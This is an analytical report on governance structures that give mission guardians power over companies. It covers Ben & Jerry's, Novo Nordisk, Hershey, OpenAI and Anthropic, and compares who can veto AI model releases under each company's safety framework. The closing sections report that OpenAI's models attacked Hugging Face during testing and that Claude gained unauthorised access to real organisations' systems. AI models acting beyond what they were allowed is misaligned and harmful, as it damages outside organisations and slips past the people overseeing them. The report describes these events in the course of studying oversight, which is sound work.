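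The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission work, to join them. They say ter Kulve called the appointment "excellent news" and that Magnum blocked it days later under the new bylaws. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January six of the board's eight members had gone and the other two had ties to the owner. Magnum reportedly plans to appoint a new independent chair, who will then choose other directors. That board might act independently, but the owner would have picked its first member.

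Magnum said it wanted to "align principles and policies" across its business, according to FoodBev's *Ben & Jerry's board pushes back against Magnum's removal of chair*. Magnum denies that it dismantled the board. In court, the owner's side argues that it validly amended the bylaws and that some directors no longer met the eligibility rules. The directors answer that a disqualification counts as a removal if it has the same effect, and that no majority of their class had asked for a removal.

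Airgas's directors won a similar argument in 2010, when Delaware's Supreme Court treated a bylaw that shortened their terms as a removal without the required vote. That decision does not bind the court here, because this case concerns a Vermont company and a contract, but its reasoning applies closely. A nine-year limit for future directors would be easier to defend than one that disqualified the chair on the day it took effect.

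The directors also say that Magnum changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent directors, which would let the owner's two people hold a valid meeting by themselves. The directors base their case on the promise about removals rather than on a right to approve bylaws, which suggests that they had no such right. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected here because it can veto bylaw changes that disproportionately harm it.

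#### What the court has decided

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, as Stempel reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. He ruled that the Class I directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, and neither did their co-plaintiff, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company had funded. Castel acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension with" those limiting the directors' power to sue, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

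That is a serious weakness because the structure depends on a promise. When the deal was announced, Food Online (2000) reported that two directors would have the power to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. There were also two Class M seats, so the right may have belonged to those directors and not to the Class I directors.

The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Claims over an unpaid $2.5 million and the money for almond farmers also survive, with Magnum replacing Unilever as the main defendant. According to Just Food, Magnum points out that the judge decided only that these claims may go ahead. Mittal is suing Unilever separately for defamation.

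Even if the directors win back their seats, they may have no way to enforce the board's authority over the social mission. The Foundation may close before the outcome is known. In July it announced that it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Why Fried and Reiter see a warning for AI

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that these guardians answer only to one another, because neither investors nor the public they are supposed to serve can replace them.

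Pay cannot make up for this. A company can reward managers for higher profits, but a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to write into a contract. Guardians therefore have no one to please and no measurable target to hit, and nothing reliably corrects them when they are wrong.

Most critics expect guardians to do too little, by giving in to investors, partners and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but add that guardians may also do too much. At worst, guardians harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and "Ben & Jerry's risk" is the chance of it happening.

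Fried and Reiter describe crises at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, two companies whose guardians investors could not remove. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever's shareholders lost money and Zinger ended up with stronger rights. At OpenAI, the failed removal of Altman endangered the investors' entire stake, and several safety-minded researchers later left. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by people with money at risk would have caused either crisis.

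They do not expect OpenAI's current directors to repeat it soon. But they think the risk will grow, because nobody can predict who later directors will be or what they will care about, just as nobody at Unilever in 2000 expected a fight over Israel.

Anthropic looked safer to them because its shareholders had a failsafe against the trustees, which the paper calls a "kill switch". They expected the threat of its use to keep the trustees from going too far. They also noted that some board decisions needed 61% of the directors unless a director chosen by certain investors agreed, and the trust's four of seven seats made up only 57%. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement was untested and that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

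### How much the case proves

Two failures are very little evidence, and they depend on which cases are counted. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the missions of their controlling bodies depend on profit, and companies such as Patagonia because they have no outside investors. Those exclusions are reasonable, but they leave only three companies. The two that failed had run for a combined total of about 25 years before their crises, which is roughly one crisis every 13 years. That is a poor record for a structure meant to last for decades, but much better than a failure rate of two in three suggests.

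The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But Unilever published disappointing results during the same few days, and a headline they cite blamed commodity prices. The pension funds sold shares worth less than 1% of Unilever's value. Jope's later departure had other likely causes too, including what Reuters called a "debacle" over the drug company GSK.

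Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he doesn't name the dispute or the side that called him. This doesn't make the paper wrong, and much of its evidence is public. But the paper relies on Unilever's court filings for several important events and describes Mittal as "anti-Israel", so its account of who was to blame deserves some caution. The directors' court brief is just as partisan in their favor.

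The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their mission is mostly right. They went to court to stop the transfer to Zinger, so they did not see it as a success. But Ben & Jerry's no longer licenses the sales, Zinger lost the English trademarks, and the directors won a promise of money for Palestinian farmers. Whether they failed completely depends on whether they mainly wanted to stop the sales or to end the company's part in them.

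#### Too much power or too little

The same events also support a nearly opposite lesson, that the mission suffered because the independent directors were too weak. They could object to a licence, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the money and the shares, and used them to get round the objection. A board that could have blocked the transfer to Zinger might have ended the sales as it intended. If Unilever had had the power to remove the directors in 2021, its shareholders might have been spared the backlash, but the mission would not have benefited, because Zinger would still have been selling ice cream in the settlements.

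More formal power might have saved the decision of Ben & Jerry's board, but formal power is not always enough. OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the business and still lost when the staff threatened to leave.

The bylaw change also complicates Fried and Reiter's categories. They treat the Ben & Jerry's directors as fully protected from investors, yet Magnum removed them in a few weeks. Fried and Reiter respond that the move's legality is disputed and that everyone, including Unilever, had behaved for more than four years as if the directors could not be removed. That is a fair account of the history, but if the courts uphold the nine-year limit, the owner had the power to remove the directors all along, and the case becomes weaker evidence about guardians whom nobody can remove.

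#### A boycott and a safety veto

Refusing to sell ice cream in a place is a political statement whose effect depends on whether someone else sells it there instead. Withholding a dangerous model can prevent harm directly, at least until a rival releases something similar. A delay is also easier to reverse, since the company can release the model later, while Unilever's transfer to Zinger was permanent. Guardians who could point to failed safety tests might also find more support among politicians and the public than Mittal's board did.

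Fried and Reiter recognise that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, but argue that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little because competitors would take up whatever those companies abandoned. This is a strong objection to a long pause by a single company, but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to fix a specific fault, because that delay could prevent an accident whatever competitors do.

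They also concede that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect the public and more likely to do too little. They hope shareholders wouldn't use it if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public anger or government intervention. But in the cases that matter most, people would probably disagree about whether the danger was real, and shareholders who stood to lose a fortune from a pause would have a strong incentive to believe it wasn't.

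Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, which changes the comparison. If the founders and employees now control the switch, as thezvi concludes, Fried and Reiter's reasoning implies that public shareholders have less protection than the paper described in May 2026.

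## Novo Nordisk and Hershey: foundations and trusts that control listed companies

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy, and the Milton Hershey School Trust controls the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. Unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the foundation and the trust own shares that carry most of the votes at their companies, even though outside investors own more than 70% of each.

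### A minority of the shares, a majority of the votes

The charities that control Novo Nordisk and Hershey hold supervoting shares, as Meta's founders do. Novo Nordisk's annual filing for 2025 lists 1.07 billion A shares and 3.39 billion B shares. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, so the A shares carry 76% of the votes even though they make up 24% of all shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns the A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings, which also owns some B shares.

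Milton and Catherine Hershey set up the Hershey trust in 1909 to support a boarding school for poor children. The table uses figures from Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* and Hershey's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026).

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the equity | 28.1% | 28.0% |
| Share of the votes | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Seats it can fill alone | All those that shareholders elect | Nine of 11 |
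| Seats that others fill | Employees can elect half as many directors as shareholders do | Holders of ordinary shares elect two |

Hershey's charter also protects the trust's majority by requiring the trust's approval before the company issues shares that would end it. The trust's supervoting shares would become ordinary shares unless it held both at least 15% of all the shares and more than half of the supervoting class. The trust could therefore sell nearly half of its holding and still cast about 64% of the votes, if it kept only supervoting shares.

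Three directors of the trust company that manages the Hershey trust also sit on Hershey's board. One of them, Maria Kraus, chairs both boards.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, with Mike Doustdar. At the same time Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, joined Novo Nordisk's board as an observer. He was due to become a full director the following year, according to Fortune (2025).

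The foundation and the company's directors then disagreed about how much of the board to replace. Helge Lund, the company's chair, and his colleagues wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree, and Lund said the foundation wanted a "more extensive reconfiguration". The directors gave way because the foundation had most of the votes. They called a shareholder meeting for November 14, and Lund, his deputy and five independent directors decided not to stand for re-election.

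Electing their replacements required only a simple majority. The foundation's candidates would have won by more than three to one even if every other shareholder had voted against them. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained, and CalSTRS, a pension fund for Californian teachers, voted against the candidates, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, an automated news summary.

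The meeting made Sørensen chair and elected three other new directors, Novo Nordisk (2025) reported that day. Another candidate, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn. Novo Nordisk announced that the foundation would not replace him at once. The foundation wanted the new board to find two candidates for the annual meeting in March 2026, in addition to Helena Saxon, whom the foundation had already nominated.

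These changes reduced the board from 12 directors to nine. Employees had elected four of the nine, so shareholder-elected directors temporarily had a majority of only five to four, down from eight to four. If one of the five had sided with all four employee directors, the foundation would have lost a board vote, though it could still have used its shares to replace that director.

The foundation took 24 days from the public announcement to replace most of the directors elected by shareholders.

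Sørensen gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but kept that of the foundation, so the person leading the controlling body now also led the board it was supposed to supervise. Novo Holdings said he would hold the new post for "a limited period of time". In February 2026 Novo Nordisk (2026) forecast that adjusted sales would fall by 5% to 13% that year because of lower prices and competition. The forecast came less than three months after the change, so it is weak evidence of whether the foundation chose better directors.

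### The Hershey sale that Pennsylvania stopped

In 2002 the Hershey trust's 17 trustees tried to sell the company to spread the trust's risk. More than half of the trust's $5.4 billion was in Hershey shares, Just Food reported at the time, so a serious setback at the company could have hurt the school the trust funds.

Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises the state's charitable trusts, and in December 2001 his office reportedly urged the Hershey trustees to diversify. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) includes this detail in a day-by-day account of the attempted sale, and also studies the attempt's effect on Hershey's share price.

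The Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on July 25. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and the company's chief executive publicly disagreed with the trustees. The trustees had enough votes to overrule him, but the attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, also opposed the sale and could take them to court.

In August, Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, the local court that oversees the trust, to block any sale while it considered whether the plan was proper. He conceded that the trust had too much of its money in one company, but argued that it had no urgent need to sell and that the public was its ultimate beneficiary. The trustees replied that they served only the school and that the trust's deed gave them full power over its investments.

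A former Hershey chief executive testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and might start with the company's oldest factory. The judge found this persuasive. He also noted that the trust's income had always covered the school's costs, and he blocked the sale on September 4.

| Date in 2002 | Event | Hershey's closing share price |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | The day before the plan became public | $62.50 |
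| July 25 | The Wall Street Journal reports the plan | $78.30 |
| September 3 | The court hears Fisher's request | $75.60 |
| September 4 | The judge blocks the sale | $72.51 |
| September 17 | The trustees reject all bids, after the market closes | $73.81 |
| September 18 | Investors react to the rejection | $65.00 |

Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, had offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, which was 42% more than the price before the news. It had also promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. The trustees debated for ten hours on September 17 and announced just before midnight that they had voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

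The next day an appeal court upheld the judge's order by four votes to one. The majority held only that he might have had reasonable grounds for the order, and did not decide whether the trustees had the right to sell. Because the trustees had given up the sale, no court needed to decide that.

The trustees promised Fisher in writing that they would not sell control of Hershey without the Orphans' Court's approval, Just Food reported. In November, Fisher announced that ten trustees were stepping down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four people from central Pennsylvania joined the board.

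Pennsylvania also changed its law that month. When a charitable trust controls a listed company that its founder gave it, the trustees must now notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state before they sell control. If the attorney general goes to court, the trustees must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, for example to avoid harming the trust's charitable purpose. The law also requires trustees to consider a company's economic importance to the community when making investment decisions.

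#### What the failed sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff argue that Fisher harmed the children the trust was supposed to help. After adjusting for ordinary stock market movements, they found that news of the planned sale raised Hershey's share price by more than 25% and that its cancellation lowered the price by nearly 12%. They estimate that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which the trust lost about $850 million.

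These figures are good evidence of how much investors valued a possible sale, but weaker evidence that the trustees had supervised the company badly. Shares in ordinary companies also tend to jump when a buyer appears. Some of the gain might have come from investors expecting a buyer to pay too much, or to cut costs at the workers' expense. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trust gave up the money wherever the gain came from. They also ran extra statistical checks, because it is easy to mistake a coincidence for an effect when studying one company.

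Blocking the sale did not guarantee jobs, since Hershey announced layoffs in 2007. The trust also became more dependent on the company. By 2016, Hershey made up more than two thirds of the trust's investments (Fortune, 2016).

The new trustees and their successors mostly used their power to block deals. They stopped Hershey from combining with its rival Cadbury in 2007 and from bidding for it in 2010, according to Fortune (2016).

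In 2026, ten of the 11 candidates for Hershey's board had joined it within the past two years or were standing for the first time. The company describes this as regular renewal. The trustees control 79% of the votes and could have brought about this change without a public dispute, so it is hard to tell how much of it they initiated.

### Research on foundation-owned companies

Two companies are too few to show how foundations usually behave as owners. Denmark offers more evidence, because foundations control many of its successful companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Researchers call these owners industrial foundations.

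The 2023 working paper *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* gives reasons to expect these companies to do worse or better than others. A foundation's directors gain little personally from profits, so they may supervise managers less closely. The company may also run short of money if it cannot sell new shares to the public. But a patient owner may suit a business that depends on long research projects.

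After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor ran the company too cautiously. Klick and Sitkoff write that he worried swings in cocoa prices would hurt the trust, so he rationed the company's products and built silos for a huge reserve of beans instead of expanding production. They think this helps explain why Hershey remained weaker abroad than its rivals.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other owners. It found that foundations were unusually stable owners. According to the abstract, the companies they owned replaced managers less often, had less debt and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

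Another working paper, *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023), tests whether foundation ownership brings more continuity among managers and directors in a sample of Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. For comparison, it notes that the average American chief executive's tenure had recently fallen from seven years to six.

In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Steen Thomsen, who led a research project with 12 researchers and 15 papers, said that industrial foundations last five times longer than other types of companies.

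The differences in profit are smaller. Earlier studies of profitability, growth and stock returns found that foundation-owned companies did about as well as others on average, or slightly better. Even equal performance is surprising, because standard economic theory predicts that owners who choose their own successors and answer to nobody will let managers become inefficient.

#### Why cause is hard to establish

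Companies that founders give to foundations are usually already successful, and the founders may choose a foundation because they already care about long-term planning. Such companies might have lasted just as long under other owners.

Survival is also a misleading measure of success for these companies. If a rival buys a company and absorbs it, the company may disappear from the records while its factories and staff carry on. A foundation that refuses to sell prevents this, so its company would survive longer even if the foundation did nothing to improve it. Low debt should also reduce the risk of bankruptcy, but a company with another owner could borrow less too.

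Low turnover among managers is just as ambiguous, since foundations may be giving good managers enough time or keeping bad ones too long. Average turnover is also a poor guide to what happens in a crisis, such as the one in 2025 when Novo Nordisk's leaders were replaced.

Klick and Sitkoff's study comes closer to isolating a cause because it follows the same company over a few weeks as the chance of a sale rose and fell. But it measures what investors expected from a new owner, not how Hershey would have performed under one.

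The business school and nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, paid for the Danish project, so some of its funders also had an interest in the results. The 2018 paper did not mention this funding, and *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added it. The results may still be right, but independent researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on it to design a company.

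### Whether a profitable mission prevents conflict

Fried and Reiter argue that the success of Novo Nordisk and Hershey should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees must keep the school funded, and would break that duty if they chose directors who put other aims ahead of profit. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives involve supporting research and other good causes, which takes money. The fourth is to provide a stable basis for the company, which the foundation can do by keeping control. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require the company to give up profitable projects.

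Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla also have controlling bodies with a mission, but no outside investors who could object to it.

The foundation's accounts support Fried and Reiter's reading. Novo Holdings (2026) reported DKK 21 billion in income and investment returns for 2025, of which about DKK 15 billion came from dividends from Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. The size of the foundation's grants depends partly on those results, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

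Fried and Reiter conclude that conflict at such companies is likely to be relatively minor. That is hard to reconcile with the disputes at Novo Nordisk, which lost seven directors, and Hershey, which ended up in court. But neither dispute was about whether to give up profit for the mission. Novo Nordisk's directors and the foundation both wanted the company to recover but disagreed about who should lead it. At Hershey in 2002, the trustees and ordinary investors were on the same side, and the town, the company's management and the state opposed them.

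A shared interest in profit therefore seems to prevent conflicts over whether to give up profit, but not other conflicts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's controlling bodies could disagree with a board both about an incompetent chief executive, as any large shareholder might, and about whether to withhold a profitable model.

Like Novo Nordisk's foundation, the OpenAI Foundation gains financially when its company does well, so their financial interests differ mainly in degree. Anthropic's trust does not gain in this way, so it resembles Novo Nordisk's foundation less closely.

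Novo Nordisk's foundation also had practical advantages when it acted. Its chair had run the company. Novo Holdings has 235 employees, and although many of them manage other investments, the foundation does not have to rely only on part-time directors. Critics fear that the OpenAI Foundation does. Sales and profits also give a drug company's owner regular evidence of how well its board is doing. An AI company's safety record can look fine until the first serious accident, so its trustees would find it much harder to show in time that a careless board should be replaced.

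The Hershey case gives more reason to think that an attorney general can be effective with limited formal power. Fisher had no vote on the trust, but he obtained a court order 12 days after asking for one. The 21 days' notice that California's attorney general receives before some changes at OpenAI may therefore be more useful than it looks. Whether an attorney general's intervention would help safety depends on what the attorney general wants. Fisher's office had urged the trustees to diversify, then fought their attempt to do so during an election campaign in which he claimed to have saved more than 6,000 jobs. An attorney general dealing with a large AI company could face similar pressure to protect local jobs, even when the charity's mission required slowing the company down.

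## Who can stop the release of an AI model

The disputes at Hershey and Novo Nordisk were about who should own or run a company. A decision to release one AI model is made far below that level, often before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. The largest AI companies describe how they make these decisions in safety frameworks, which are published documents that explain how they test their models for catastrophic risks and who acts on the results.

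A safety framework is not part of a company's charter or bylaws, so by default managers can change it without asking directors or shareholders. But California requires large AI developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It is unclear what counts as a violation.

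A person or committee can hold any of four powers over a release: to be informed of it, to advise on it, to veto it, and to replace whoever decides. Only a veto stops a particular model directly. Replacing the chief executive may do more in the long run, but it can easily come too late, because a company that cuts off access to a released model cannot undo attacks already carried out with it.

### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

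Suppose OpenAI has a new model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests and write up the results. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. Roughly, a High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical model creates an unprecedented danger.

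A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

The group cannot block anything. It makes a recommendation to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate, who makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Under the framework, management can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Altman or his delegate appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

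OpenAI may no longer have the preparedness team that supplies the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the team still exists.

The rules in OpenAI's framework on who can overrule Altman predate the company's current structure. They allow the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to review decisions and demand reports, but only "the Board" can reverse a decision. OpenAI now has two boards, and its 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general lets the SSC halt a release. In practice, both the SSC and the company's board can veto a release.

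The framework's decision rules do not require Altman to wait for either body. The SSC gets "visibility" into the process, which entitles it to be informed but does not add a step that management must complete. The private contract that gives the committee its approval right may require more. If it doesn't, the SSC's part-time members have to spot a problem and step in before the release date.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers similar topics for regulators in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the older document for details of who decides on a release. It also makes the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for overseeing serious risks under EU rules. OpenAI can presumably replace those directors, so they are unlikely to constrain it much.

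OpenAI can change both documents without a board vote. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on changes to the Preparedness Framework and management decides, as with a release. The legal department oversees changes to the newer document. OpenAI presents important changes to the SSC and the Irish directors "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval. The SSC could probably object under its general power to require safety measures, but it would have to take the initiative.

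These rules matter more now because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after an upcoming model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

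### Anthropic: two executives decide, with one exception

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, gives the final decision to chief executive Dario Amodei and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, which covers the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. Colleagues look for weaknesses, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it. They must promptly share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only after they have approved the report.

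The policy does not cover disagreements between the two executives. Read literally, it requires both to approve, which would give the officer a veto. But the officer is an employee whom Amodei could presumably replace unless the board protects the post.

The exception concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a world where competitors have similar ones. A company might argue that its risky model does little harm because people could get the same help elsewhere. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, which gives the trustees their own veto.

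A veto is sensible when a company justifies a release by pointing to its competitors, because every company in a race can make the same argument and none of them has to slow down. OpenAI's rule for similar situations gives no role to a board. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided it publicly admits doing so, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

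However, Anthropic's exception does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major" role in a decision. The obvious candidates are the two executives making the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, describes a lower bar, under which the board and trust must approve any decision based partly on marginal risk, but that may only be a looser summary of the same rule.

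The veto is also limited to risk reports and does not cover individual releases. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not explicitly require the board or the trust to approve it.

The directors can always step in under ordinary company law. But law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board make release decisions.

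#### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's managers have less freedom to rewrite their framework than OpenAI's do. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. The trustees cannot block a change, so the board could remove the trustees' veto over marginal risk. If the trust has filled all four of its board seats, the board would need the vote of at least one director in those seats to do this.

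Despite the need for board approval, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The April 29 version gave the trustees more power (Anthropic, 2026). They can now demand an outside review of a risk report, and the company must get their approval for the choice of reviewers and brief them regularly.

Outside reviewers could help trustees who lack technical expertise, but the reviewers cannot stop a model's release. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and its policy does not require the company to wait for their comments before releasing a model.

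Before the July version, Anthropic had to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal cuts. The company made this change to protect very sensitive information as it grew. Employees have no formal say over releases, but they can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and the company must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

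#### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL does not describe the committee's powers. The July policy gives the committee no role and refers only to the whole board, so it is unclear whether the committee approves every major release or only reads reports.

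The committee has two members, so by default it can act only if both agree. Neither is a founder or manager at Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to object. Anthropic praised Narasimhan's experience of getting powerful new technology to people safely, and a drug company must produce evidence of safety before it can sell a product. But neither man is an AI specialist, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

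### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 left release decisions to managers, and none reserved them for the parent company's directors. If a Google DeepMind model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds, an internal governance body had to accept a "safety case" before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. At Meta, a leadership team decided after research and product staff had reviewed the remaining risk. xAI planned to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

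Directors could still intervene under company law, though founders' votes decide who the directors are at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (xAI's owner).

The table combines the frameworks with the default rules of company law. The last three rows reflect the 2025 frameworks, which may have changed since.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who must be told | Who can overrule | Can the framework change without a board vote? |
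|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The SSC, which can also demand reports | The SSC or the company's board | Yes |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board and the trust, after the decision | The board; also the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | No |
| Google DeepMind | Staff | An internal governance body | No director, by default | Alphabet's board | Yes, by default |
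| Meta | Research and product staff | A leadership team | No director, by default | Meta's board | Yes, by default |
| xAI | Staff, including risk owners | Managers under Musk | No director, by default | SpaceX's board, though Musk can replace it | Yes, by default |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, where bodies other than the founders have real powers, the four powers fall as follows.

| Body | Be informed | Advise | Veto a release | Replace the chief executive |
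|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's SSC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's company board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with six of eight outside directors |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes, through shared directors and the SSC | Yes | Through the SSC | Indirectly, by changing the company's directors |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Yes | Yes | Apparently | No |
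| Anthropic's board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's trust | Yes | Yes | Only over marginal risk | Indirectly, through the directors it elects |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the strongest power specifically over safety, because it can stop a model without persuading management or most of the company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a much narrower veto, but it controls more of its company's board, which can dismiss the chief executive.

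### How the companies have used these powers

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that a power to stop a model proves little until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. They would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe a process for doing so. They also warn against simply counting stops, since a good challenge may change a decision before anyone needs to block it.

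By this standard, the SSC has the best public record, although that record is little more than the two requests for delay that Kolter described in court. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release altogether.

The best-documented recent pause at OpenAI appears to have come from management. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, the company announced stricter security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes these steps without mentioning the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

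By August 18, OpenAI had slowed its testing and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release.

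These expensive steps show that OpenAI's management will sometimes slow down without an order from a committee, though the SSC may have pressed for them in private. The public record does not show what would have happened if Altman had wanted to continue and the committee had objected. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful that month, because its models' attack on Hugging Face had just become public.

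That attack showed a limit of any power over releases, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a UN scientific panel found that engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The SSC could have stopped the tests only if someone had recognised the problem and told the committee.

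After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and eventually found four incidents of its own, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. This requirement is useful when the company has already recognised how a model is dangerous, but it would not have revealed these incidents any sooner.

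Anthropic's trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, a person familiar with the matter told the journalist Cory Weinberg. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. Attending meetings gives them a chance to object before a decision, a chance that the written policy mostly does not guarantee. However, there is no publicly known case of the trust or Anthropic's board vetoing a release, so nobody outside the company can tell whether either has ever changed management's plans.

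Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to publish so little. She thinks OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general protects the public better than the company's earlier proposals. But like other critics, she worries about the directors who sit on both boards.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

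Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement for each company on each criterion.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best rule found anywhere for each criterion would have scored 75%, the largest such gap among the study's four areas. One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow governance rules from older industries, while some methods for measuring AI risk do not exist yet.

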